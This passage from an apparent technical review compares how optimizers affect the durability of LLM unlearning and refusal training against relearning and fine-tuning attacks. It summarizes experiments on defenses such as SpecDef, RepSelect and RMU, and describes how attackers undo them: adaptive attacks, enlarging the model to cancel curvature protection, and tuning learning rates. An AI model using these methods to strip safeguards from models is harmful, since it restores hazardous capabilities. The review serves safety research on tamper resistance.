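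The table gives results for the Harry Potter books. The verbatim score measures how closely the model reproduces the original text, and retained knowledge is the model's pre-quantization score on questions from the retain set. SignSGD is gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient component, and randomized smoothing averages the loss over small random changes to the weights.

| Optimizer | Verbatim score with NPO, before and after quantization | Verbatim score with GradDiff, before and after quantization | Retained knowledge with NPO and GradDiff |
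|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.8, 85.3 | 99.8, 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Adam | 0, 48.5 | 0, 60.5 | 53.7, 46.0 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0, 30.7 | 0, 23.9 | 35.9, 25.3 |
| SignSGD | 0, 15.6 | 0, 36.5 | 44.5, 36.7 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0, 34.5 | 0, 0.6 | 54.6, 26.8 |
| SAM | 0, 30.0 | 0, 13.4 | 35.2, 44.5 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7, 16.2 | 12.3, 11.5 | 36.6, 26.8 |
| Hybrid | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 54.8, 48.5 |

The sign-based methods lose less of their forgetting than Adam does, but they also retain less knowledge. On the news articles, signSGD with GradDiff did no better than Adam. Their verbatim scores after quantization were 27.2 and 26.2, respectively.

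The hybrid alternates between blocks of Adam and zeroth-order steps, ending on a zeroth-order block. It had the best results in the table on both forgetting and retained knowledge. Its advantage was smaller on the news articles. With GradDiff, the hybrid's verbatim score there rose from 9.2 to 19.0 after quantization, while 1-bit Adam ended at 11.8.

### Zeroth-order steps

A zeroth-order method estimates the gradient without computing it. It moves all the weights a short distance $\mu$ along a random direction $u$, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the losses:

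$$\hat g = \frac{\ell(\theta+\mu u)-\ell(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu}\;u .$$

It usually averages several such estimates. On average, the result points along the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which each value is the average loss over nearby weights. The researchers expect this smoothing to make the unlearned model less sensitive to later changes.

They describe the zeroth-order method as much more robust to quantization than the others. Its scores barely changed, but it had left more of the text memorized before quantization. Its verbatim score after quantization was never the lowest for either objective on either MUSE dataset, even excluding the hybrid. Quantization also damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. With GradDiff on the books dataset, the quantized model scored 4.0 on the knowledge it was meant to forget and only 11.0 on the knowledge it was meant to retain.

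The paper labels these last two scores as results after an attack, but they probably come from quantization, because the original model's score for knowledge of the books drops from 59.4 to 36.8 under the same label. Further training on the books would be unlikely to lower that score. The relearning results are therefore clearest in the paper's plots.

In those plots, the zeroth-order models had recovered the least of the forgotten material after 100 relearning steps on MUSE. Randomized smoothing was the best of the first-order methods, and the sign-based methods beat Adam only occasionally. For the hazardous biology test, the researchers retrained Zephyr 7B on 40 texts from the forget set. The hybrid resisted relearning better than Adam, 1-bit Adam and SAM, and after more passes the zeroth-order method did better than the hybrid.

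The effect on general ability depended on both the optimizer and the objective. The original Zephyr model averaged 53.3% on three general benchmarks. Under the RMU objective, the average was 53.4% for Adam, 48.9% for the hybrid and 41.5% for the zeroth-order method. Under NPO the order reversed, and the averages were 33.1% for Adam, 35.9% for the hybrid and 41.1% for the zeroth-order method.

On TOFU, the probability of the forgotten answers after NPO was 0% with Adam and 30.4% with the zeroth-order method, compared with 14.8% for a model that had never trained on those authors. The zeroth-order method had removed less, so relearning had less to restore. Its model still scored lower than Adam's as relearning continued, so incomplete forgetting can't explain the whole difference. The hybrid provides cleaner evidence because it also started at 0% and resisted relearning better than Adam. Its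 utility score was 61.5, compared with 53.2 for Adam and 63.2 for the original model.

The training settings were not equal across optimizers, though. On hazardous biology, the first-order runs had 150 steps and learning rates up to 0.00001, while the zeroth-order and hybrid runs had up to 400 steps and learning rates up to 0.00005. The researchers chose checkpoints by how much ability the model kept, but did not hold disruption fixed.

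### Separate basins

To explain the robustness, the researchers tested linear mode connectivity. They took the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from two unlearning runs and evaluated the models on the straight line between them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

If the scores stay stable along the line, the two models count as being in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. The sign-based solutions were connected to Adam's in this way, but the zeroth-order solution was not. The researchers infer that zeroth-order unlearning reaches a different basin, one that is harder to leave through later training.

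The change in verbatim score along the line between the two models is weaker evidence for separate basins than it looks. On the books with NPO, Adam's model scored 0 and the zeroth-order model scored 20.7, so the score had to change between them whether or not they were in separate basins. A model between the two that performs worse than both would be stronger evidence. Even then, separate basins would not explain why one is harder to leave than the other.

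### Whether this counts against whitening

Sophia, the one second-order method tested, did worst, but this doesn't contradict the case for whitening. The published comparison of Sophia with the other optimizers covers quantization, not relearning. Shampoo and SOAP also approximate second-order methods, but they use Kronecker-factored preconditioning. Sophia's curvature estimate is diagonal, so its result is not evidence about Kronecker-factored methods.

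An optimizer's grade also doesn't clearly predict how robust Muon should be. Muon is a version of Shampoo without history, so it resembles a second-order method, which suggests it should be fragile. But it also discards the sizes of the gradient's singular values, much as signSGD discards the sizes of the gradient's entries. This makes it resemble a compressed first-order method, which suggests it should be more robust than Adam.

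The zeroth-order result might even support the idea that spreading the update makes unlearning more durable. In a 4,096-wide layer, a random direction $u$ is a matrix of random numbers with a stable rank of about 1,024. If durability came from spread alone, zeroth-order unlearning should last longer than Adam's, and it did.

But almost all of this spread is noise. If the gradient of a model with $d$ weights stays constant and each of $T$ steps uses one random direction, then about $T/d$ of the total change's squared size lies along the gradient. For 1,000 steps and seven billion weights, this is about one part in seven million. To test whether the noise itself makes relearning harder, one could add random noise of the same size to a model unlearned with Adam and repeat the attack.

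The version of the paper published in 2026 lists Muon and Shampoo among the untested optimizers and safety alignment among the areas not covered. A later study of quantization, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), uses AdamW. The closest result for a whitening optimizer is still the lower recovery that Choi and colleagues found with SOAP.

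### Flatness as a rival explanation

Durability might depend on how flat the loss is around the unlearned weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as an adversary that changes the weights by some $\delta$ of limited size. The developer minimizes the forget loss $\ell_f$, which is low when the model has forgotten, under the worst such change:

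$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_r$ is the loss on the retain set and $\lambda$ its weight. For small $\rho$, the worst change points along the gradient, and the first term becomes

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\rVert .$$

This is SAM's objective, so SAM penalizes a steep forget loss. The gradient of the penalty is $\rho H_f v$, where $H_f$ is the curvature of the forget loss and $v$ is the gradient of that loss scaled to length one. SAM therefore also depends on curvature, although the practical algorithm avoids computing $H_f$.

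Fan and colleagues combined NPO with SAM and four other ways of smoothing the loss. The table shows the accuracy of Zephyr 7B on hazardous biology, averaged over five random choices of relearning texts. The original model scores about 64%.

| Method | General knowledge | Before relearning | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
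| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO + randomized smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

All the models start from nearly the same accuracy, so their accuracies after relearning can be compared. SAM resists relearning best, though training on 60 texts still restores much of the knowledge. All the models score 11 to 16 points below RMU's 57% on general knowledge, so the comparison covers heavily disrupted models. SAM also changes the loss as well as the step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

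The size limit in the derivation is too small to describe a real attack. Fan and colleagues use $\rho = 0.01$ for all the weights together. One Adam step with a learning rate of 0.00001 can move seven billion weights a combined distance of 0.84, which is 84 times as far. SAM may still flatten the loss over longer distances, and the plotted landscapes do look smoother, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

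The flatness and location explanations also overlap. In the linear-layer model of relearning, with input variances of 100 and 1 along two directions, a change of 0.1 along the dominant direction and a change of 1 along the minor one each raise the relearning loss by ½, so they cause equal forgetting. The relearning gradient is 10 for the first change and 1 for the second, so a penalty on the gradient would favor the minor direction. SAM might therefore work partly by moving the edit there. Comparing the weight changes from NPO with and without SAM along the principal components of the activations would show whether it does.

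The results for SAM in the previous section were mixed, and Xiao and colleagues add that its gains often came with a loss of utility. A flatter loss can evidently help, but these results don't establish that it generally causes durability.

### How much the learning rate can do

The experiments so far concern unlearning. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that refusal depends heavily on settings other than the optimizer. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless instructions with AdamW and counted unsafe answers to 520 harmful prompts. With standard settings, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 16.0% of the prompts unsafely after fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. Changing the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation steps and number of passes over the data lowered this to 4.6%, while its instruction-following score rose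 from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

An answer counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so the exact rates are uncertain. GPT-4o's harmfulness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell, from 1.59 to 1.34. The benefit was smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where unsafe answers fell from 57.5% to 48.9%.

Distance from the original weights seems to explain part of this. Across their runs, models that moved further gave more unsafe answers. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with earlier ones at every step, which limits the distance, lowered the unsafe rate to 2.7%. The researchers also added random noise to the original weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, refusals disappeared, while the ability to follow instructions declined only slowly. Random noise is spread over many directions, so a later change can damage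 refusal even if it is widely spread.

Kim and colleagues varied the later fine-tuning, not the safety training, but their result is relevant to optimizer comparisons. Changing AdamW's settings changed the unsafe rate by a factor of more than three, so a difference that large between Adam and Muon could come from a poorly chosen learning rate.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each optimizer, with the same number of trials. If accuracy after an attack varies between trials with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 30 trials will beat the average by about 6 points and the best of five by about 3.5, even if all settings are equally good. Choosing settings by the forgetting and disruption measured before the attack avoids this bias. Batch size, number of passes, weight decay and attention normalization should also match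 across optimizers, and Qi and colleagues point out that weight decay and attention normalization often don't.

Besides holding disruption equal, researchers should match the forget loss, because a model that has forgotten less has less to relearn, as the zeroth-order result on TOFU showed. A single pair of models usually can't match on both, so researchers can save many checkpoints from each run, record each one's forget loss and divergence on ordinary text, and attack them all. They can then compare the optimizers at equal forgetting and at equal disruption.

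Several seeds are necessary because both the unlearning run and the attack involve chance. The averages from Fan and colleagues cover different attack texts, but not repeated unlearning runs. If accuracy after the attack has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{2/n}$$

with $n$ runs per optimizer. This is 4.2 points for one run and 1.9 for five. A difference of 2 points would need 18 runs each to reach twice its standard error.

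Researchers should use base models pretrained with each optimizer and vary the amount of pretraining text, because that amount can change which optimizer does better in fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* reports that Muon gives a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting after pretraining on little text, but AdamW does better beyond a certain amount. Muon still reaches a lower pretraining loss at every amount tested.

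The attack should use the same data and optimizer on every model, with the learning rate tuned separately for each model. The choice of attack optimizer matters. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) found that a defense designed around gradient descent was less effective when relearning used Adam.

Even with all these controls, Muon and Adam would differ in more than their spectra. To isolate the spectrum, one could take the weight change from an Adam run, make its singular values equal while keeping its directions, and rescale it so that it causes the same disruption as the original. If the altered model forgot as much as the original and then resisted relearning better, the flat spectrum would be the likely reason. If it forgot less, the size added along weak directions was probably noise. The same procedure works for refusal training if one measures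 the rate of compliance after the attack instead of recovered knowledge, and checks that the model still answers harmless requests.

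## Experiments: when relearning uses a different optimizer

The durability of a safety change depends on both the optimizer that made it and the optimizer later used to train the model further. The experiments so far, including the ranking of optimizers by grade in *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025), mostly compared choices of the first optimizer. Developers control only that choice, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further with a different optimizer.

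### Slow directions under a whitening optimizer

If dominant directions recover first only because gradient descent moves fastest along them, a whitening optimizer should reduce the difference in recovery speed between dominant and other directions. This is an inference from the update rules, not a measured result.

Suppose again that a layer's inputs have variances of 100 and 1 along two directions, and that safety training changed the weights by $d_1$ and $d_2$ along them. The relearning gradient is then $100\,d_1$ along the dominant direction and $d_2$ along the minor one. Gradient descent steps in proportion to these values. Muon without momentum moves by the same amount $\eta$ along both, so it reverses a change of size $d$ in $d/\eta$ steps, whatever the variance. The table shows how long the minor direction takes to recover compared with the dominant one.

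| Safety update | Change along dominant and minor direction | Relative time with gradient descent | Relative time with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 10 and 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Flattened | 1 and 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Full inverse | 0.1 and 1 | 100 | 10 |

If relearning uses Muon, only the size of the change matters, so slow directions give a flattened safety update no extra protection. The full inverse might keep part of its advantage, because it can make a larger change along the minor direction within a disruption budget. In the earlier budget example, the full inverse's largest change was 0.1, compared with 0.014 for the flattened update, so Muon would need about seven times as many steps to reverse it.

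Noise could restore the difference between directions. Muon's average step becomes proportional to the gradient when noise dominates, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that noise dominates along minor directions. Adam should fall somewhere in between, since it evens out directions only where they line up with individual weights.

### RepSelect's adaptive test

Sondej and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this inference, an adaptive attack on models unlearned with RepSelect. The attack largely confines relearning to the minor directions that RepSelect edits, so in effect it uses a preconditioned optimizer, though one closer to the full inverse than to Muon. The table gives the highest per-token probability of the unwanted answers over ten passes of each attack.

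| Model and forget set | Before any attack | After ordinary fine-tuning | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hazardous biology | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, animal abuse | 12.8% | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, hazardous biology | 2.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, animal abuse | 9.0% | 18.3% | 10.2% |

The adaptive attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning in all four settings. Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing how RepSelect works gives an attacker no advantage.

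That conclusion holds for this attack, but the attack is weak against every model. In the original Llama model, which had unlearned nothing, the attack raised the probability of the animal abuse answers only from 15.6% to 16.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to roughly 20%. On biology, the attack moved the model unlearned with NPO only from 13.6% to 13.7%, while ordinary relearning undid about half of NPO's reduction. The low recovery in the table is therefore partly due to how little a model learns from updates along minor directions.

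The test does count against the idea that minor directions are durable only because they are slow. Sondej and colleagues tuned the attack's learning rate so that relearning leveled off within the ten passes, and more time would probably not have helped the attacker much. As Xiao and colleagues suggest, the attacker's data may not contain what the model lost. If so, no optimizer could restore it.

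But the adaptive attack also suppresses the dominant directions, which a whitening optimizer would keep. Muon would work on the dominant directions and the others at once, and these results don't show how much it would recover. The test also covered only two models and two datasets because computing power was limited.

### A protection designed for gradient descent

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* gives some evidence that a protection can depend on the relearning optimizer. The paper defines the delay as the model's excess error on the forget set, added up over the whole of relearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss, it derives the bound

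$$0 \le \text{delay} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,(\ell_0 - \ell_*),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest curvature, $\ell_0$ is the forget loss when relearning starts, and $\ell_*$ is its minimum. If each step leaves at most a share $1-\lambda_d/\lambda_1$ of the excess error, adding up the errors gives a geometric series whose sum is the bound.

The proposed method tries to raise both parts of the bound. It adds noise to the weights, which should make the curvature more uneven, and it uses gradient ascent to raise the forget loss. But because this is an upper bound, raising it allows a longer delay without guaranteeing one.

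The researchers relearned image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent, and the versions with added noise generally combined a long delay with good accuracy on the retained data. The image generator Stable Diffusion doesn't train well with plain gradient descent, so they used Adam for it. In that case, adding both noise and gradient ascent to two existing unlearning methods slightly shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 for one and from 530 to 507 for the other. The paper attributes this reversal to Adam's dynamics.

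However, the model, the task and the measure of error changed along with the optimizer. The protected generators also produced better images of unrelated subjects, so they may have been easier to retrain because they were less damaged. Relearning the same classifiers with both optimizers would distinguish between these explanations.

### Slowing all training through curvature

Other protections try to make any further training slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, analyze how far this can work. High curvature $L$ in one direction forces gradient descent to take small steps in all of them. For a convex loss, even the best method that uses only gradients needs a number of steps that grows as

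$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}$$

to get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum $\theta_*$ from a starting point $\theta_0$. A 10,000-fold increase in the curvature $L$ makes this number 100 times as large.

The SpecDef method raises the curvature while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. It enlarges the leading singular values of some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect. For example, replacing a weight of 1 with the product of 1,000 and 0.001 leaves the output unchanged but makes it 1,000 times as sensitive to the small factor as it was to the original weight. The curvature of a squared error along that factor is therefore a million times as large.

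When SpecDef was strong enough, every relearning run with AdamW diverged. The researchers define divergence as a doubling of the model's perplexity on ordinary text, and they count it as a success for the defense because it leaves the attacker with a broken model. SpecDef also withstood fine-tuning on harmful answers, which is closer to an attack on refusal, but it had to be much stronger before every run failed.

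### What the curvature-aware optimizers did

Rosati and colleagues then tried Muon and two optimizers that estimate curvature separately for each weight, Sophia and AdaHessian. None of the three overcame SpecDef at high strength. Muon did best, about as well as Adam, followed by AdaHessian and then Sophia. At the weakest strength tested, SpecDef seemed to help Muon, which reached the target in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 without SpecDef, but individual runs varied widely.

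Muon evens out the directions within a weight matrix, but it can't change the overall curvature, which still limits its step size. K-FAC, an approximate second-order method, has a different weakness because it approximates curvature layer by layer and leaves out the interactions between layers, where SpecDef puts the sharpest curvature. On a small classification problem where chance is 50%, K-FAC's accuracy fell from 84% to 62% after SpecDef and Adam's fell from 81% to 65%, even with both optimizers retuned for the modified network.

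Muon's failure here provides little evidence about safety changes along minor directions. Those changes would be slow to reverse because of differences within a layer, which whitening removes.

The researchers also tested the optimizers on earlier defenses without SpecDef. Sophia and AdaHessian were often more effective than Adam, while Muon was slow. But Muon was also slow on the unprotected model, so it helps to compare each optimizer with its own baseline. On that comparison, the protection from RMU, an unlearning method, varied widely. At each optimizer's fastest setting without divergence, RMU more than tripled the number of steps Muon needed to reach the target, nearly tripled it for Sophia, and raised it by only a quarter for AdaHessian.

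Rosati and colleagues take Muon's poor results as a sign that the earlier defenses don't rely on uneven curvature. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that RMU mainly changes dominant directions, where learning is already fast and whitening can do little to speed it up. The comparison may also understate what Muon can do. Muon was fastest at the end of the tested range of learning rates, so its best rate may lie outside it. Muon is also at a disadvantage on models pretrained with Adam.

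### The limit of convergence-rate control

An attacker who knows that a model has this kind of protection can undo it by making the model larger. Rosati and colleagues prove how the cost grows. If the largest singular value of the protected weight matrices is $M$, the attacker can bring it down to

$$M^{1/k}$$

with a model about $k$ times as large. Tripling the size would reduce a value of one million to 100. The cost to the attacker grows linearly with $k$, while the curvature that protects the model falls much faster.

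The test used a language model with 360 million parameters and SpecDef in every layer, at three strengths, each ten times the one before. Undoing the protection required a model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large, respectively. At the highest strength, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which is still modest.

The result also applies to defenses other than SpecDef. The paper proves that if a network's inputs and the derivatives of its activation functions are bounded, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any defense that works by raising curvature without limit must therefore enlarge those matrices, so the same attack applies. The paper concludes that such defenses can help prevent the accidental loss of safeguards and deter attackers with few resources, but can't stop well-funded ones.

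The proof does not rule out every form of durability. RepSelect relies on where the change lies rather than on large curvature, as would a whitened safety update. Rosati and colleagues say their framework leaves room for defenses based on how directions align, but they found such protection fragile in the earlier methods.

### What one robustness figure means

Testing with a single relearning optimizer gives an upper limit on durability. A model that withstands 500 steps of AdamW may fail sooner under another optimizer, or under AdamW with a different learning rate. Rosati and colleagues tried several learning rates against TAR, an earlier defense that simulates attacks during training. Relearning did not reach the target within 510 steps at the lowest rate, but took 66 steps at a higher one. None of the earlier defenses they tested withstood ordinary fine-tuning once they varied the learning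 rate.

The limit matters less when the developer keeps the weights. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API decides which optimizer runs, so a test with that optimizer measures the risk the company faces. For open weights, the relevant figure is the lowest one across all the optimizers an attacker might use.

*DETER* (2026), which proposes suppressing knowledge during pretraining, attacks each model with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. AdamW attacks were slower than Muon attacks on the Muon-pretrained models, so testing only with AdamW would have made those models look more durable than they are. For each model, the researchers chose the fastest learning rate and checked that the next lower and higher rates did worse. They reported the amount of fine-tuning text needed as a multiple of what a model pretrained on filtered data needed, which cancels out some of the differences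 between optimizers.

To test whether whitening makes safeguards more durable, researchers could train the same safeguard with Adam and with Muon, then run relearning on each version with gradient descent, Adam and Muon. If the Muon-trained safeguard lasts longer only because recovery along minor directions is slow, its advantage should be large under gradient descent and shrink under Muon. If the attacker's data lack the missing information, the advantage should persist under all three. Measuring recovery along each direction, as Xiao and colleagues did, would show whether the difference arises in the directions the theory predicts.

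For refusal, the first outcome seems more likely, since almost any set of harmful requests can teach a model to comply. The test would also need more than one kind of attack. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks and found that fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts was usually the most damaging. Defenses added during alignment training mostly failed. The Llama 3 and Qwen3 families also differed in whether post-training made models easier or harder to tamper with, so a result from one family may not hold in another.
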